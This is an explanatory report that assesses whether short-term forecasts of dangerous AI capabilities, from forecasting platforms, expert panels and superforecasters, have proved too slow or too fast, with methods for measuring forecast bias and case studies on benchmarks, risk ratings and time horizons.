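# Are short-term forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities too slow or too fast?

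## What counts as too slow or too fast

A short-term forecast of a dangerous AI capability is a prediction, made less than about two years ahead, of when or how well an AI system will be able to do something that could cause large-scale harm. Examples are breaking into computer networks, helping an amateur make a biological weapon, persuading large numbers of people and automating AI research itself. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers rely on such forecasts to decide which safeguards to build and by what date. Many of the forecasts have now come due, so we can check whether they erred in one direction. A forecast was too slow if AI performed better than predicted or gained the capability sooner, and too fast if AI performed worse or gained it later.

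Developers and governments use overlapping lists of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. It defines harm as severe if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* covers only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which could bring every other capability sooner.

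### Why the direction of an error matters

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their harms emerges slowly. A government may entrench ineffective rules if it acts early, or leave people exposed to harm if it waits for proof. An accurate forecast eases this dilemma, while a biased one makes one of the two mistakes more likely.

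Developers can have little time to prepare for a dangerous capability. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The test results had come in over a few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Isolated test environments and stronger protection for a model's files take time to build, so a forecast that is too slow leaves them unfinished when the model arrives.

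Forecasts that are too fast also do harm, because they draw money and staff towards a threat that has not come, and after a few false alarms people stop listening. The two errors may not be equally harmful. People could die if a safeguard against a biological weapon comes too late, while an early one may cost mostly money, so a planner might sensibly prepare for a date earlier than the forecast. That safety margin belongs in the plan rather than the forecast, because if the forecaster has already moved the date earlier "to be safe" and the planner then adds a margin, nobody knows how large the total margin is.

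### Terms

The lead time of a forecast is the time between making it and the date that settles it. A forecast made in March about the end of December has a lead time of nine months. Resolving a question means comparing the forecast with what happened. Resolved questions accumulate slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a large tournament on existential risk, 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes.

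A median forecast is the middle answer of a group or, for one forecaster, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Some groups consist of superforecasters, a term from forecasting contests that the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) defines them as the most accurate 2% in each contest year. The questions covered topics such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Only a record of AI forecasts can show whether the skill carries over to AI.

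A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Its scores are convenient to forecast until the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation.

The task time horizon is harder to read correctly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives agents (models that act through software tools) more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also estimates how long each task takes a human expert, in most cases by paying experts to attempt it. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to this human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives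 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A forecast should be checked against an outcome at the same success rate, because comparing a forecast of the 80% horizon with a measured 50% horizon will make the forecaster look too slow. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

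### Three ways to measure direction

Suppose that on 1 January the best model scores 20% on a hacking benchmark. A forecaster's median forecast for the end of December is 50%, with a one-in-ten chance of a score below 35% and a one-in-ten chance of a score above 70%. On 31 December the best score is 65%, so the forecast was too slow. There are three ways to express the size of the error.

One way to tell is to find where the outcome fell in the forecaster's own distribution. A score of 65% sits at about the 80th percentile, so the forecaster had put roughly 80% of the probability on lower scores. On its own this is weak evidence that the forecast was too slow, because one outcome in five should land that high or higher even if the forecaster's probabilities are right. Over many questions, right probabilities would put about a tenth of outcomes below the 10th percentile, another tenth between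 the 10th and the 20th, and so on. Each question yields a number u = F(x), the probability that the forecast gave to a result no higher than the outcome x. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, explain that a chart of these numbers should be flat and that bias usually tilts it into a triangle. The numbers cluster towards 100% if forecasts of AI are too slow, and towards 0 if they are too fast.

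That reading works only if a higher number always means faster progress. Questions about dates therefore have to be reversed, because an earlier date is a lower number but means faster progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) also reversed benchmarks on which a lower score is better, then applied the test to 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The outcomes as a whole were consistent with an even spread, but only because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Forecasts were too slow on benchmarks and too fast on computing power and the number of research papers. An even spread across questions on several subjects is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts on any one subject were unbiased.

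For yes-or-no questions, which have no range for the outcome to fall in, we can check forecasts by counting how often the predicted advances happen. Advances that forecasters rated 30% likely should happen about three times in ten. If they happen six times in ten, the forecasts were too slow.

The second measure is the pace ratio, which is actual progress divided by forecast progress over the same period. In the invented case it is (65 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 1.5, so the benchmark moved 50% faster than the forecaster expected. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too slow, and a ratio below 1 means it was too fast. The ratio needs only a median forecast, so it can be used for scenarios and essays that give no probabilities. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, graded itself this way.

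The pace ratio, which is actual progress divided by forecast progress, depends on the scale and the starting point. If a time horizon of 1 hour is forecast to reach 4 hours but reaches 8, the ratio is 7 / 3, or about 2.3, when measured in hours, and 3 / 2, or 1.5, when measured in doublings. Doublings are the better scale for a quantity that grows by doubling. The effect of the starting point can be seen in a survey analysed by Epoch AI, a research group, in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. The best score was 55% when the survey opened and 71.7% a few weeks later, after a new model appeared. The pace ratio is 0.78 from the first baseline and 0.56 from the second.

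The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) averages over categories of prediction for its headline estimate that the world moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power. The group reasonably argues for averaging by category on the basis that computing power is a less direct sign of progress than capability.

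The third measure is the number of months early or late. If the score in the invented case rose steadily, it passed 50% at the end of August, four months before the forecast date. Planners need this number most, but it means little without the forecast's lead time. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that the leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June; OpenAI reached it in October. Four months is a large error for a forecast that looked two months ahead, though it would be a small one for a ten-year forecast.

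Measuring forecast errors in months makes forecasters look slower than they were if only completed events are counted. An overdue event is easy to leave out because we know only the minimum number of months it will be late. Early events are therefore counted as soon as they happen, while late ones are missing until they happen, and some never do.

### Bias and overconfidence

A forecaster can be badly wrong without being biased towards slow or fast forecasts. Suppose two people each give an 80% range for 20 quantities. About 16 outcomes should fall inside each person's ranges, but only ten do. The first person has nine outcomes above the range and one below, so they are biased towards slow forecasts and probably overconfident as well. The second has five on each side and is only overconfident. Their ranges are too narrow, and moving them all upwards would not help. In a chart of where outcomes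 fall relative to the forecasts, overconfidence produces a U shape, with too many outcomes at both ends, while ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

Counting how often forecast ranges contain the outcome cannot separate bias from overconfidence. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 87% of the 80% ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, slightly more than they should have. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, so at least part of that shortfall comes from bias rather than overconfidence. Prieto found clearer evidence of overconfidence in the Metaculus tournament. When a forecast there was too fast, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated ranges, it would fall between the 10th and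 the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

### Why fifty questions may hold the information of three

The even-spread test works best on questions with unrelated answers, but AI questions that settle in the same year are closely related because a single advance can move most of them. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were such an advance in late 2024. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, the reasoning model that shifted the SWE-bench baseline. It also raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made in the weeks before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median in the weeks after was around 10% above it. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together,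 perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, then by a standard formula their average carries as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 questions are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since 1,000 questions would be equivalent to 3.3.

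Suppose that 35 of 50 outcomes came in above the median forecast. If the questions were independent, this would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too slow, since a fair coin gives 35 or more heads in 50 tosses only about once in 300 tries. If the questions are so closely related that they give only as much information as three independent ones, the result is more like two heads in three tosses. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of even spread in most applied work for this reason. A large crowd does not solve the problem, because if 421 people forecast the same score, their forecasts are all tested against one outcome. A record that covers several years does help, when it includes different surprises and some years without any.

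### Four kinds of target

Forecasters have used "dangerous capability" to mean four different things, and an error in forecasting one does not necessarily imply an error in forecasting the others.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to make and to check, and they make up much of the record. But results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". METR, for instance, uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and it found that agents did worse on messier work.

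A company's own risk rating seems closer to the danger itself, but it is a decision, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule this out. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. They may have underestimated the models or the company's caution, and the rating alone does not show which. Ratings can also apply to a model that the public cannot yet use, as with Astra. A company can also drop a category while forecasts about it are still open, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025, which left that survey question without an answer.

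Trials measure AI's effect on people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, and the difference in their results is the uplift. If 20 of 50 novices complete a laboratory procedure with AI and 10 of 50 without it, the AI has doubled the success rate. This is closer to what a planner wants to know than any test score is. But trials are slow, so the model tested may be several months behind the newest by the time the results appear.

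Real-world harm matters most, but it is the hardest outcome to use for checking capability forecasts. A capability causes harm only if someone wants to misuse it, obtains any materials the attack needs and gets past the defences. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A year with little harm is therefore weak evidence that a capability forecast was too fast. Someone may even have prevented harm by adding a safeguard in response to the forecast.

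## The record of public forecasting platforms

Public forecasting platforms are websites that collect predictions from many people and combine them into one. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts and a second figure, the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to people with better records. Hypermind pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. On Manifold, people trade shares in possible outcomes, and the prices serve as probabilities. These sites record each question and its resolution rules in advance, so we do not have to rely on anyone's memory of what they expected. Most analyses of their AI forecasts date from 2021 to 2023, before the first reasoning models, so they are better evidence about past forecasts than about current ones.

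### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The two best known are MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. Forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. The best MMLU score was 44% when the contest began, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Forecasters expected it to reach 57.1%, and it reached about 68%. The actual gain was therefore about 7.5 times the predicted gain on MATH and 1.8 times on MMLU.

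Both outcomes fell in the far tails of the forecasts. The errors on the other two benchmarks were smaller. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecast, and recognition of images altered to fool the model improved somewhat more slowly.

The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too fast. The longer-range forecasts are better evidence because moving the deadline by a day makes no difference to them. The same forecasters had predicted a score just over 50% for June 2025, and Minerva reached that level three years early.

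Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may partly explain their errors. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented that the limit might have pushed the MMLU outcome outside his 90% range, but he expected that the MATH outcome would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate MATH forecast in a tool without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, a level Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt had himself thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH aggressive, so the mistake was not limited to people outside the field.

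Forecasts for the following year were better, at least on Metaculus. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts made in July and August 2022 with the scores of June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but slightly higher. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too slow on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing advances would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Both platforms had access to the same public information, so a slow forecast on one is poor evidence about forecasting platforms in general.

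### Early reviews of Metaculus

By contrast, the first review of Metaculus's AI forecasts, from July 2021, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, according to Prieto, whose tournament study came later. The review covered 64 resolved questions, but most of that evidence came from 41 about whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, the chance of so few happening would be about 1 in 40, but AI questions from the same period are rarely independent. On 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than forecast in eight cases and slower in eight. Only two of the 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast range, which suggests overconfidence more than bias.

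In 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, partly to answer a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance. It scored those forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the median of users' forecasts scored 0.207 and the weighted Metaculus prediction scored 0.182. The forecasts also beat a simple baseline on the other 88 questions, which had numerical or date answers.

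These scores cannot show whether forecasters were too slow or too fast, because they penalize errors in both directions equally. A forecast of 30% for an advance that happens scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, the same as a forecast of 70% for one that does not happen (0.7² = 0.49). Some of the questions were also about laws, company funding and export bans rather than what AI could do. Lawfare, a national security publication, described a Metaculus tournament on cybersecurity in which forecasts on the 32 yes-or-no questions were about 50% more accurate than the site's average. That is encouraging for cyber forecasting, but it does not show whether those forecasts were too slow or too fast.

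### Opposite errors in the AI Progress Tournament

Prieto's July 2023 study tested the direction of forecasting errors. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had commissioned the tournament's 111 questions, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto used the Metaculus prediction when each question closed. A breakdown of the 69 questions by subject shows that errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the pooled result. If the forecasts had been sound, about half the outcomes in each row would be above the median, and about a quarter would fall in each of the last two columns.

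| Subject | Questions | Outcome above the median forecast | In the fastest quarter of the forecast | In the slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Computing power and prices | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Prieto found that the difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, though less securely for the economic indicators.

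Many of the benchmark errors came from forecasters who expected no change. On COCO, a test of finding objects in images, they put half their probability for June 2021 between 57.3 and 57.6 points, close to the record at the time. A new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed, and the outcome was 58.7. Prieto did not find the jump unusual compared with the longer trend. Forecasters seem to have given too much weight to a few months with little progress.

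The forecasts that were too fast have more varied explanations. The largest error was in forecasting graphics chip performance per dollar. Forecasters expected a score of about 69 per dollar for January 2022, but the actual score was 23 because chip prices had risen sharply. In comments on the study, Prieto attributed this to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both temporary.

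Prieto also doubted whether several of the measures track AI progress. Some questions used a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a few of the top machines lack the graphics chips used for AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. His criticism does not apply to another non-benchmark measure, the most computing power anyone would use to train an AI system by February 2023, which is a direct input to AI progress. Forecasters' median was about 57,000 petaflop/s-days, and the outcome was about 32,000.

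The evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is limited. The 32 questions cover only 13 benchmarks, several of them at three different dates, and a single new model could resolve more than one question. Almost all concern image recognition or language processing, and none measures a dangerous capability. Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. Most of the questions had resolved before or just after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he thought forecasters had probably become more bullish since. An earlier series of 34 resolved Metaculus questions showed no bias, but it was too small to divide by subject.

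Lead time made no clear difference to accuracy, but the study could not rule out a large effect. Prieto used a log score, which rises with the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast spread evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and each extra point means twice as much probability on the outcome. He estimated that each extra day of lead time changed the score by between −0.002 and +0.002 points. Lead times ran from about four months to two years, and over 600 days the change could be as large as 1.2 points in either direction, which is more than the average score of 0.7.

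The direction of the benchmark errors seems to have varied with lead time. Of 11 questions that closed four to nine months before they resolved in June 2021, seven had outcomes in the fastest quarter of the forecast. Of 11 that closed about 22 months before they resolved in February 2023, only three did, and five had outcomes below the median. One reason may be that researchers lost interest in some of the benchmarks. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% at all three dates. This is weak evidence, because there were so few questions, against the idea that AI forecasts underestimate progress more as lead time increases.

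### Cyber and biological forecasts since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated Prieto's test on platform questions about AI that resolved after June 2023. Metaculus opened a question on whether its users would keep underestimating benchmark results, but its recent research is mostly about AI systems as forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of AI bots and found no statistically significant difference. The most recent broad scoring of AI forecasts, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), concentrates on panels and named people, so we have to look at individual questions to assess the platforms.

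The clearest cyber example is Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), eight forecasters had a median of 70.3%, with the middle half of their probability between 59.3% and 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcome as 82%, so the forecast was somewhat too slow. Traders in a small Manifold market with the same title did better. They gave a 62% chance to a score of 75% or more, and their median fell in the 75% to 85% band, which contained the outcome. We do not know how close to the deadline they traded, so the two forecasts may not be comparable.

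Forecasters were too slow to expect OpenAI to report a "High" rating for biological risk. In January, six forecasters on Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the end of 2025. By early July, nine forecasters on the same question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), had moved only to 40%. OpenAI had warned in June that it expected to reach this level for biological weapons, and it gave the rating to ChatGPT Agent in July, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Forecasters seem to have given little weight to OpenAI's warning, even though OpenAI would decide the rating.

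Neither miss is strong evidence against the forecasts. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to a Cybench score above their upper quartile and a 27% chance to a High rating. If the forecasts were sound and the two outcomes independent, both would occur about 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.27). Better models make both outcomes more likely, so the chance of both is probably higher.

Metaculus opened two further questions on 1 July 2025, about when OpenAI would first report each risk level. Each shows only one forecaster's view. In *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025), the forecaster expected a High rating in April 2026, about nine months after it arrived. In *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), the forecast for High was also April 2026. That was wrong by at most about four months in either direction, because OpenAI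 was still preparing for its first High cyber rating in December 2025 and had already rated earlier models High by August 2026. The same forecaster expected a Critical cyber rating in April 2027. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that level, the forecast looked about eight months too slow, although failing to rule out a capability is weaker than reporting that a model has it.

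Forecasts of actual attacks have so far resolved in the expected direction. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), 29 forecasters gave a 5% chance, about three weeks ahead, that someone would report such a break-in before 2025, and nobody did. On a question from the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), 84 forecasters gave about a 1% chance that people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and this did not happen. These results cannot show whether the forecasts were sound or too slow. If the true chance of a reported break-in had been 15%, three times the forecast, there would still have been an 85% chance of no report.

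### Who picks the questions and who answers them

Question writers decide which kinds of progress the platforms record. Several recent questions on dangerous capabilities, including those on Cybench and OpenAI's weapons rating, came from the open 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed. The platform and survey forecasts are separate but resolve on the same events, so treating them as independent evidence of slow forecasting would count the same surprise twice. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its ratings also affected the Metaculus question *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, on which eight forecasters gave a 40% chance of a High rating.

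Questions without an early deadline add to the undercounting of late events. In July 2024 Metaculus opened *When will AI pass Chollet's ARC* (2024), a question on when AI would score 85% on a set of visual puzzles. The median forecast among four forecasters was July 2026, and the question resolved about 18 months before that, in December 2024. If AI had not reached the score, the question could have stayed open until the end of 2199.

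Another weakness is that the recent questions on Cybench and OpenAI's ratings had only between one and nine forecasters each. Prieto's study found that larger crowds were no more accurate, but its questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each. Manifold excludes markets with fewer than 15 traders from its own calibration figures, and hardly any of these forecasts would meet that standard.

The AI Progress Tournament scored worse than Metaculus as a whole, even though it offered prizes, which are supposed to attract careful forecasters. Its average log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site and makes them harder. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat.

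Some of the best-informed people also choose not to forecast. One participant in the Hypermind contest commented that he had declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Another commenter replied that using such knowledge makes a market more accurate, and a third said it would break a promise to the company that shared it. If people with early access keep that promise, platform forecasts will not reflect what they know, even if the platforms offer money for accuracy.

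## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The organiser of a panel chooses the forecasters, asks them all the same questions and can compare one kind of forecaster with another. Forecasting platforms are open to anyone, and some of their questions on dangerous capabilities drew fewer than ten people. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two panels on AI, a tournament in 2022 and a monthly survey that began in 2025. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016.

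### The persuasion tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

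By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025).

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
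|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too slow, and the superforecasters' were slower. The four results are related, so we cannot multiply their probabilities to get the chance of all four happening. That chance can be no higher than the probability of the least likely result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors and a somewhat better one for the experts'.

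The tournament is useful background on short-term bias but does not test it directly, because the forecasts were made years ahead. The olympiad result came almost three years after forecasting stopped, and in that time developers released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Someone who failed to foresee those advances in 2022 might still forecast well a few months ahead.

The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may partly reflect a general tendency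 to expect technology to advance, rather than a better understanding of AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Judged by their individual forecasts, neither group beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Continuing the trend would therefore not necessarily have predicted the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

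### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better test because some of its questions settle within months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who have answered monthly surveys since June 2025. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

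For most numerical questions, each person gives a median forecast and a range that should contain the outcome half the time. The "median expert" forecast is the middle one of the experts' median forecasts.

In summer 2025 the panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier, as of 1 January 2026. The best model had scored 19% in Epoch AI's tests that April. The median expert expected 31%, and the typical expert's range was 23% to 41%. Superforecasters gave similar answers. In November the forecast still looked accurate, because the record had been 29% since August. By the end of the year the record was 40%, according to Todd. The forecast was therefore too slow, with a pace ratio of (40 − 19) / (31 − 19), or 1.75. The outcome was just inside the typical expert's range.

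The same experts did much worse on the next date. Their median forecast for 1 January 2028 was 55%, and the typical expert's range was 38% to 70%, but Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. That is slightly above the top of the typical expert's range for 1 January 2031, which was 93%. The experts made the 2028 forecast almost two and a half years ahead, a little beyond the short term, but AI passed it within about 14 months.

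In their written reasons, panellists with high and low forecasts both thought that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the top. One panellist with a high forecast expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%, while those with low forecasts commonly thought the fastest progress was already over. Others doubted that language models could do advanced mathematics at all, or that AI companies would find it worth the money to try.

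Programming is closer to a dangerous capability, because AI that programs well could help automate AI research. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the best score at the end of 2025.

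This error is large, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel received the question, no leading model had solved more than one. A forecast of 14% meant about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, so the models probably improved less than the jump in the top score from one to five suggests.

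The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and machine learning. The panel was surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the longest published horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. AI had therefore made nearly all the progress that experts and superforecasters expected by December before the survey closed.

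By October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. That would be two doublings from the baseline of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 1.2 doublings, so the pace ratio would be about 1.7. Todd also dates the 3-hour mark to April, presumably because he uses the model's release date rather than the date of METR's measurement. If so, the published baseline was already out of date while the panel was answering.

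The experts' longer forecast implies much slower growth than their short one. If the horizon goes from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, it doubles about every seven months. The median expert then expected it to reach 8 hours only in 2030, a doubling roughly every three years. These are medians of separate questions and need not come from the same people, but the experts as a group seem to have expected the recent trend to continue for the rest of 2026 and then slow sharply.

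LEAP also differs from the 2023 Metaculus tournament, where forecasts were too slow on benchmarks but too fast on economic indicators. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July.

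Some of these results come from forecasts that AI exceeded before their settlement dates. These results exaggerate the bias, because forecasts that were too fast can't be counted until their dates arrive. The forecasts for the end of 2025 do not have this problem. The FrontierMath score and the share of work tasks both exceeded those forecasts, but by much less than the early results did. LEAP's short-term forecasts were therefore too slow, but probably by less than the most striking examples suggest.

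LEAP has so far produced little evidence on dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute studies some risks separately, including through forecasts about virology tests and laboratory work, but in May and June 2026 it asked the LEAP panel about major harms. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. That date is too distant to show whether their forecasts tend to be too slow or too fast.

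### When AI would match the superforecasters

The panel also forecast when AI would become better at forecasting than superforecasters. The question used ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute published these medians in February 2026, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports them.

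In October 2025, the superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable, as de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. If parity is close enough to count, the superforecasters' predicted date was about a year and a half too late and the experts' was at least three years too late. People who simply extended the trend did better. They had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

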